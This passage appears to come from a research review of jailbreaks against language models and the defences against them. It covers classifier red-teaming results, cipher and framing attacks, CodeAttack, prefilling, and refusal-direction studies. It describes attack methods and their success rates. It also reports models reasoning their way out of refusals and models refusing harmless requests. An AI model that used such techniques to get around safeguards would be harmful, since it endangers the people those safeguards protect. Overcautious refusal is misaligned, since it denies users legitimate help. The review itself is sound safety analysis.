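To compare the designs, they offered outside testers up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single jailbreak strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it satisfied at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a strategy that succeeded on at least six questions.

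Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query. Four of the strategies against the older system worked on all eight questions and, by the testers' estimates, took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one strategy against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

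These counts are small. If the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the queries, regardless of design, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

### Reducing the cost

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of filters because it used a larger model to check replies. In the next version, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which made the final decision.

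A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, so the developers could set it to flag exchanges readily. It was about a third of the size of the larger classifier and sent it about 10% of traffic. If screening everything with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, using the two in sequence takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this sequence reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

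The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it produces many internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers estimated about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

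Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is difficult, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple training method would penalise the probe for correctly scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger the filter. They then weighted the training loss at each position *t* by

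w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ), summed over all positions s.

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 1%, 5% and 95%. A harmless opening to a harmful exchange therefore has little effect on training. If the whole exchange is harmless, the weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which would block the rest of the reply.

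The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

A probe could have a particular advantage over a separate classifier on encoded text. To answer an encoded request, the model has to work out at least part of its meaning, and its activations may reflect that meaning even when the classifier can't decode the text. The paper doesn't report results for encodings alone, so this is a guess.

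### Results for the final system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The table compares all four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities / red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
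|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost, which fell about 40-fold from the exchange classifier to the final system. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model when they were published. If the older system in the table cost about the same, the final one would add less than 1%.

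Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody in the programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, but this was still a serious failure because the strategy that exposed the vulnerability worked on at least six.

The safety ranking of the newer designs is uncertain. If the final system were no safer than the oldest, it would still have had at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time, by the same calculation as before. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable less than 5% of the time. However, the queries weren't independent, and the researchers changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two designs, they replaced half of the questions and gave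 testers sample questions with marking schemes.

Experts outside the reward programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find strategies that its testers had missed. These strategies worked on all the questions against the two-classifier version. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system, but the paper gives no separate success rates for their tests. During development, ordinary software bugs, rather than classifier errors, sometimes let harmful requests through.

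The system ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, and would have refused 0.05% of queries. The published rate for the first Constitutional Classifiers was 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of those older filters refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign.

The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system correctly caught, so the false-alarm rate must be slightly lower. Because the figure is an average over all traffic, some users may still be refused much more often. If 1% of queries were about biology and all the refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5% of biology queries.

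### Ciphers against the deployed classifier

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured capability loss and also tested their 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests, collected replies from three Claude models, and recorded how many exchanges the classifier failed to block.

Most of the jailbreaks had evasion rates near zero, including some that greatly reduced the model's ability, so making a disguise harder to read did not guarantee that it would get past the filter. Some complex ciphers evaded the filter on 52% to 92% of requests, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Automated search has also produced prompts that defeat deployed classifiers.

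An evasion rate can overstate how often attacks succeed. If the model refuses a request, or misreads it and writes nonsense, the classifier may have nothing to block, and the exchange will count as an evasion. The ciphers that evaded the filter most often were also hard for the models, so some of those exchanges may have contained no useful answer.

The low rates should also be interpreted with caution. A jailbreak that evades the filter 10% of the time would still fail on all 25 requests about 7% of the time. The test also included no encoded harmless requests as a control, so the classifier may have been blocking the ciphers regardless of content. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic can't rule this out, because few ordinary users write in ciphers.

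A small classifier can stop enciphered text that it can't decode by blocking anything that looks like a cipher. This partly avoids Wei and colleagues' requirement that a safeguard be as capable as the model. But the classifier has to recognise the format as suspicious, which is difficult when the disguise consists of ordinary words.

### Thirteen techniques on three models from 2025

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) compared models from three companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They applied 13 techniques to 81 harmful requests from public sets and sent each version once, for a total of 3,312 test cases including the plain requests.

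The researchers divide a model's defences into four "checkpoints". Two apply to the input and two apply to the output. In each pair, one responds to wording and the other to intent. They designed each technique to get past a particular checkpoint. The checkpoints are a way to sort techniques and don't describe known components. The researchers saw only the final replies, so they couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter.

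A judge graded each reply from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). When only grade 3 counted as a success, 22.6% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 25.8% for GPT-5 and 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted rate,

weighted rate = (1/n) × Σ (grade/3), summed over all n replies.

This came to 52.7%. The two rates can differ greatly. For example, a model that always gave grade 1 replies would score 0% on the binary count and 33% on the weighted one. The next table gives weighted rates for the techniques that change only the request's wording or characters.

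| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Letters replaced by similar symbols | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Request split into pieces | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Harmful terms replaced by euphemisms | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Replacing letters and splitting the text did slightly worse than asking plainly. The difference on GPT-5 was tiny, about two grades across all 81 requests, but the techniques clearly didn't help on any of the models. In some replies, Claude pointed out the attempt to break up the request and then refused. Simple, well-known character tricks seem to have lost the advantage that some encodings had in 2023. The study didn't test heavier ciphers or stacked encodings, which might have given different results.

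Euphemisms roughly doubled the weighted rate on GPT-5 and Claude, and giving the request a legitimate-sounding purpose raised it much further, to between 45% and 72%. As in the 2026 experiments on combinations, framing had a larger effect than disguising the characters.

One group of techniques combined a legitimate-sounding purpose with an unusual answer format and an instruction to avoid harmful words. On GPT-5, the binary rate was 61% for this group and 7% for techniques that supplied only a purpose. On Gemini, the rates were 34% and 33%. The researchers didn't test the format and the wording instruction without the purpose, so the higher rate on GPT-5 doesn't establish synergy.

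The high rates for reframed requests probably overstate the danger. Several techniques turned the request into a question about how to detect or investigate a crime, and a good answer to that may be legitimate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the three models under test. It was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether the reply fulfilled that request. Its verdicts matched a manual check on 91 of 100 replies, which is reasonable accuracy but not enough to confirm small differences between models.

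### Figures for models released in 2026

Developers have since released stronger models, which they report resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, and its filters may stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests fixed jailbreak prompts separately from attacks that develop over several turns, which are closer to what a persistent attacker would do. In October 2026, Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported OpenAI's results for two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both resisted multi-turn attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts OpenAI tested.

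Jailbreak resistance does not always improve from one version to the next. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for release in November, OpenAI found that resistance had declined, and it changed how the models respond to high-risk requests. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the change only partly fixed the problem.

Anthropic's most capable models depend heavily on filters. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A jailbreak rate measured on one therefore doesn't predict the rate for the other in those two fields.

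These safeguards can affect far more users than the 0.05% refusal rate in Cunningham and colleagues' test suggests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent suspicious queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters did this in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session can contain many queries, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the filters could hinder ordinary users, and let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

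Soon after Fable 5's launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to resolve without an agreed list of what a filter should stop. Anthropic later published a list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

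Another jailbreak technique led to US export controls. Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That rate covers one known technique, which Anthropic could prepare for, and doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed.

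In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind, for Fable 5.1. There could still be many less serious jailbreaks, so this finding can't be converted into a success rate. As a precaution, Anthropic had set the model's filters to block some harmless and borderline requests, though they caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters had at launch.

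None of these figures measures the success rate of combined encodings. OpenAI's 91.5% covers a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Anthropic's 99% covers a single technique. The Gemini rates come from 2.5 Pro and may not hold for Gemini 4. The closest figure for a recent model comes from the red-team study of Claude Fable 5, in which fixed obfuscations succeeded on 0.04% of attempts, but that rate doesn't show what combining them would add.

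## Explanations of why refusals fail on unusual text

Filters limit the harm from a failed refusal, but they don't explain the failure. The usual explanation is still mismatched generalisation. Written out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Pretraining covers many forms of text.
2. Refusal examples cover few of them.
3. The ability to follow instructions transfers to the forms that refusal examples miss.
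4. Refusal depends on cues that those forms lack.
5. So models refuse harmful requests less often in those forms.

The conclusion follows from the claims about instruction following and refusal cues alone. The claims about training data explain how a model could come to behave this way. Outsiders can therefore check the argument by testing how models respond, without needing the training data, which are private for most commercial models.

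### Testing the premises

Researchers can check what pretraining covers when a model's training data is public, as with Olmo 3. For commercial models, they infer it from what the models can do. A model that reads Base64 without being taught how in the prompt must have learned to do so during training, though not necessarily in pretraining.

The range of refusal examples used to train commercial models is also inferred, because outsiders don't know how many encoded requests the refusal data for GPT or Claude models contain. Developers may well have added some since 2023. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) describes the usual practice as training models to answer commonly illegal instructions with direct refusals, but Olmo 3's refusal data also include disguised requests.

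There is better evidence that instruction following transfers to unusual text. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled almost as many harmless requests in Li and colleagues' encoding as in English. Instruction following doesn't transfer to every kind of unusual text, since even strong models misread some ciphers.

A narrow range of training examples can't by itself explain why refusals transfer less well than instruction following, because most instruction-tuning examples are presumably in ordinary text too. One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, in many forms, and far fewer refusals. Instruction tuning would then strengthen something the model could already do, while refusal training would have to add something new. Pretraining a model on many more refusals could test this conjecture.

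One of Li and colleagues' experiments directly supports the claim that refusal depends on familiar cues. Llama 3 8B learned to refuse in their encoding when trained on encoded refusal examples, but hardly learned to when trained on English ones.

The cues themselves are less clear. *Intent Laundering* found that removing alarming words from English requests greatly increased compliance. But Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that alarming words mattered less than harmful content. Kwon sorted 480 English prompts into four equal groups by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded harmful. In a logistic regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (e^5.12), and alarming wording by about 9 (e^2.20).

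The two results are compatible if models refuse in response to an open description of harm rather than to particular words. Kwon's harmful prompts without alarming words still described harm openly, such as one that asked how best to destroy a boss's car. The rewrites in *Intent Laundering* removed alarming words but may also have made the harm less obvious. A cipher hides both the words and the description until the model decodes them.

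### CodeAttack and distance from ordinary language

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether refusals weaken as a request looks less like ordinary language. It put each of the 520 AdvBench requests inside an unfinished program, which stored the request as a single piece of text, as separate words in order, or as separate words in reverse order. The study made one attempt per request at temperature 0, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

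| Model | Whole sentence | Words in order | Words reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93 | 93 | 82 |
| Average | 51 | 68 | 78 |

The average success rate rose from 51% to 68% and then to 78%, as mismatched generalisation would predict. But it rose at both steps for only three of the eight models: Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4. For the other five, reversing the words lowered it. Ren and colleagues report that smaller models struggled with the reversed format and tended to take the first word of the request as the whole task. Huang and colleagues later found a similar pattern with invented alphabets.

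The researchers also ordered the three formats by their own judgement, without measuring how far each one was from ordinary language or from the models' refusal data.

Ren and colleagues propose that refusals are weaker in less common programming languages. In a test with 50 requests, changing the program's language from Python to Go raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. However, C++ reached 72% on the same model, and they count C++ among the popular languages. The results on the later GPT-4 fit their explanation better, with 16% for C++ and 40% for Go.

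Ren and colleagues also suggest that code training gives models a bias towards completing programs, even when the result is harmful. To test this, they put a harmless sorting program before the attack. Success rose from 32% to 42% on the later GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. Adding the same program to plain requests left success at 0%. With 50 requests, the change on GPT-4 could be due to chance. The larger change on Claude 2 gives some support to the competing objectives explanation, because the encoding of the request stayed the same while the bias towards completing the code presumably grew.

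### The same request in different structures

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a standard for models. The standard applies to pairs of inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, such as a request in one message and the same request spread over several. A model meets it if a safe reply to one input guarantees a safe reply to the other.

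Across the models tested, an average of 21.0% of attacks succeeded in a single message and 24.1% over several messages, but the two structures often succeeded on different requests. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. Testing only one structure would therefore have missed many failures in the other. The prompts also included a suggested opening for the harmful answer, so competing objectives probably contributed to the success rates in both structures.

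The differences were larger with images. GPT-4o complied with 10% of harmful requests in plain text and 37% when the words were spread over several images. Gemini 1.5 Flash complied with 3% in plain text and 72% when all the words were in one image.

Unusual structure didn't always weaken refusals. Neither Gemini model complied with any requests translated into Welsh or Tamil, though they complied with 2% to 3% in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet even refused 69% of harmless requests in two unusual image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining. If so, the reverse of the usual assumption about training data is true for those formats, and the model has learned to refuse the format itself. This is also a guess, because the training data is private.

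They then built a defence based on this argument. A model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, this defence reduced the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. A widely used alternative, NeMo Guardrails, reduced the success rate about as much but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

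GPT-4o both rewrote and answered these requests, so it could evidently refuse most of them once they were in a familiar form. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o had to state each request's "core intent" when rewriting it, which may have made the harm more explicit than in the original. Ordinary paraphrasing by GPT-4 had done much less against CodeAttack, lowering its success rate by at most 12 points on any of five models.

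### Refusal as a direction inside the model

A harmful answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect that the request was harmful or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out which happened. They can treat each set of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

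r = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions).

They did this at several places in the model and kept the r that controlled refusal best. Removing the part of every activation that lay along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

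Removing the refusal direction barely affected other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without it and 79.9% with it. If refusal is that separable from a model's other abilities, those abilities could carry over to a new form of text while refusal does not.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects this direction by attaching a nonsense suffix, optimised to defeat refusals, to 128 harmful requests for a small Qwen model. Activity along r fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions, but stayed high with a random suffix of the same length. The parts of the model that contributed most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. They tested only one suffix on one model, and the requests stayed in plain English, so the result may not apply to encoded requests.

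They also caution that r could represent refusal, "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, compares a model's activations at two positions in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, group by whether the model will refuse. A harmful request that the model will answer is therefore grouped with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

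The researchers tested this by giving the model a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", which suggests that the model now represented the instruction as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This second result is weaker evidence because "No" is a typical refusal word, so the push might have produced it even if the model had represented the instruction as harmful. The researchers accept that their refusal direction may encode little more than the tendency to produce such words.

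Later papers complicate the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 sets of refusals. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a model's limitations or a vague request. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had similar effects on its behaviour, which the paper attributes to a shared core with additional features for each category. Kwon also found that the decision to refuse was spread over many directions in Qwen models, but not in SmolLM2, another small open model.

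Refusal is not robust even though it is spread over many features. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in four models, and that six jailbreaks weakened that direction by up to 83%. The paper's remedy is to find a direction that controls refusal, block it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat with each new direction. This training reduced the average success rate of the six attacks to 1.6%. It should help when a jailbreak suppresses a refusal signal, but it may help less when an encoding prevents the model from recognising harm.

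### Unrecognised harm and recognised harm

These measurements can show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but still didn't refuse.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for both in 18 languages. They translated 385 harmful requests and 385 closely matched harmless ones, gave them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones. They measured the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

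The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all but the languages with the least training data. It was this high even in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, in which the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represented the harm but that the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the later layers, so the models seem to have stopped representing the harm.

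Their success rates are less reliable than this comparison. They counted any coherent reply as a success unless an automated judge classed it as a refusal, and they checked coherence only by the reply's language, characters and length. By this measure, requests in Scottish Gaelic succeeded 98% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, but Souly and colleagues had found that most of GPT-4's replies to requests in that language were vacuous or incoherent. The probes show only that information about harm is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

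There is less evidence about encodings. In an exploratory test, Kwon found that role play and changes of tense left the harm signal in place, while Base64, Morse code and reversed text removed it in models that couldn't decode them. Kwon had predicted that this effect would shrink steadily as models got larger, but a test at three sizes refuted the prediction. In a model that had learned to read an encoding, Li and colleagues found a harm signal weaker than in English but still present. Encoding thus seems to weaken the model's recognition of harm, whereas in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play attacks most of the signal was present at the request and faded before the reply.

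The two failures need different remedies. If the model doesn't recognise the harm, developers can train it on harmful requests in that form or convert the text to a familiar one. If it recognises the harm but still complies, they can strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (2026) does this with fine-tuning that ties the model's harmfulness and refusal directions together. Developers can also build a filter that reads the harm signal directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, such a filter caught 75% of persuasion attacks on a Qwen model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Neither approach would work on an encoded request that leaves no harm signal.

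### Rival explanations

Several other explanations have been proposed as alternatives to mismatched generalisation, and more than one may apply to the same attack. The table gives a distinctive prediction of each and the remedy it suggests.

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Encoding reduces refusals of harmful requests while harmless requests still work | Refusal examples in more forms, or decoding before judging |
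| Competing objectives | Success depends on what the added instructions ask for, even in plain English | Training in which refusal outweighs other goals |
| Overload | Harmless extra work of equal difficulty reduces refusals as much | A separate check with its own computation |
| Shallow alignment | Success depends on the opening of the reply | Training that affects the whole reply |
| Failure to decode | Harmless requests fail too, and harmful ones get useless answers | Stricter scoring, and new tests as models improve |

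Failure to decode requests explains many apparent successes on small models and many low success rates. Broomfield and colleagues found that models understood only 2.8% of Welsh and Tamil instructions shown as images, compared with 44.8% of those given as text. This probably explains why image attacks in these languages succeeded less often than in English. But GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled nearly all harmless encoded requests, so failure to decode can't explain why it complied with harmful requests far more often when they were encoded than when they were in English.

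Li and colleagues' refusal training is also evidence against overload as the main cause of failed refusals in their experiment. Reading an encoded request took Llama about the same work whether its refusal examples were in English or in the encoding. If that work had left too little capacity to recognise harm, encoded examples should not have helped so much more than English ones. Overload may still matter for harder ciphers or for prompts with many tasks.

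Competing objectives explain the effect of framing well, but they do not easily explain why letter substitution affects refusals, because it adds no instruction to be agreeable. The exception would be if the examples that trained the model to read the encoding also trained it to answer everything written in it.

### Shallow alignment and the opening of a reply

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. This would help explain why a reply that opens agreeably, as in prefix injection, so often becomes harmful.

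Kwon tested this by writing the agreeable opening into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Refusals by Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 100% to 3%, although the requests were in plain English and the model had already processed them. A probe gave the requests the model answered an average harm score of 0.975, about the same as the 0.966 for requests it refused without the attack. The model had therefore represented the harm in the requests it answered.

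Kwon then added the harm direction back at different points in the reply. Adding it over the first half, which included the prefilled words, restored refusals on 42% of requests. Adding it over the second half restored them on 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first token restored them on 9%. Refusal therefore depended on an early stretch of the reply rather than on a single token.

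A version of the model without safety training also depended on the prefilled words. Blocking the early reply's attention to them reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking a comparable amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Most of the effect appears to be ordinary text prediction, in which each word makes a consistent continuation more likely. These experiments used small models, and prefilling was less effective on the larger Qwen2.5 7B, which still refused 24% of the time.

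Shallow alignment can explain why the opening of a reply matters, but not why encoding the request changes that opening. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, Base64 worked far better when both the request and the reply were encoded than when only one was, so an unfamiliar request or an unfamiliar opening was usually not enough by itself.

Developers can make models refuse further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its method produced an average suppression of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference optimisation, and made models more resistant to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts, partway through a reply, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the model's activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless exchanges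 much better than those at ordinary words do. The separation improves as the reply gets longer. This could help with an encoded request if the answer makes the harm clearer than the request did, but an encoded answer might not do so.

### Partial transfer and decoding before judging

Refusals do transfer, often quite far, which is the best argument against a strict version of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 still refused most harmful requests when only the request was in Base64. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models learn a refusal direction that works across languages, though how clearly they separate harmful from harmless requests varies by language. Adding a vector computed from successful jailbreaks let through 20% to 70% of previously refused requests, and subtracting it restored nearly all refusals.

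So unfamiliar text seems to weaken the signal that triggers a refusal, by an amount that depends on the model and the form of the text. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that refusal depends on familiar text alone, but it is harder to refute because almost any refusal rate on encoded text is compatible with some degree of weakening.

A model that reasons before answering may avoid much of the problem by decoding the request and then judging the plain-language version. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that could encourage this. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. The model then generates example answers with the relevant safety policy in the prompt, so that its reasoning refers to the policy. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, which teaches it to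 recall the policy unaided. Finally, OpenAI improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

OpenAI gives an example in which o1, its first model trained this way, received a request in ROT13 for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The prompt included an instruction not to print the decoded message. In its private reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified an apparent attempt to get around the policy, checked the request against the policy, and refused. Unlike GPT-4 with Base64 in 2023, o1 decoded the request before replying, so an instruction about the form of the reply didn't prevent the decoding.

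OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. The announcement gives no separate success rate for encoded requests, so the ROT13 example shows that a model can decode a request and then judge it, but not how reliably it does so.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of decoding more clearly. They trained Llama to write out each encoded request in English before answering, without reasoning about policy, and its harmful compliance fell by almost two thirds.

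Later reasoning models mostly resisted the ciphers in *MetaCipher* better than other models did. But in *Three Minds, One Legend*, o4-mini, a later model in the same series as o1, complied with most requests at least once in many attempts, so training this series to reason about policy had not made its refusals reliable on obfuscated text.

Reasoning can also weaken refusals. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code, with no harmful examples, sometimes reasoned their way out of refusing, for example by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. A model that did this after decoding a request correctly would fail because of its judgement rather than the unusual form of the text.
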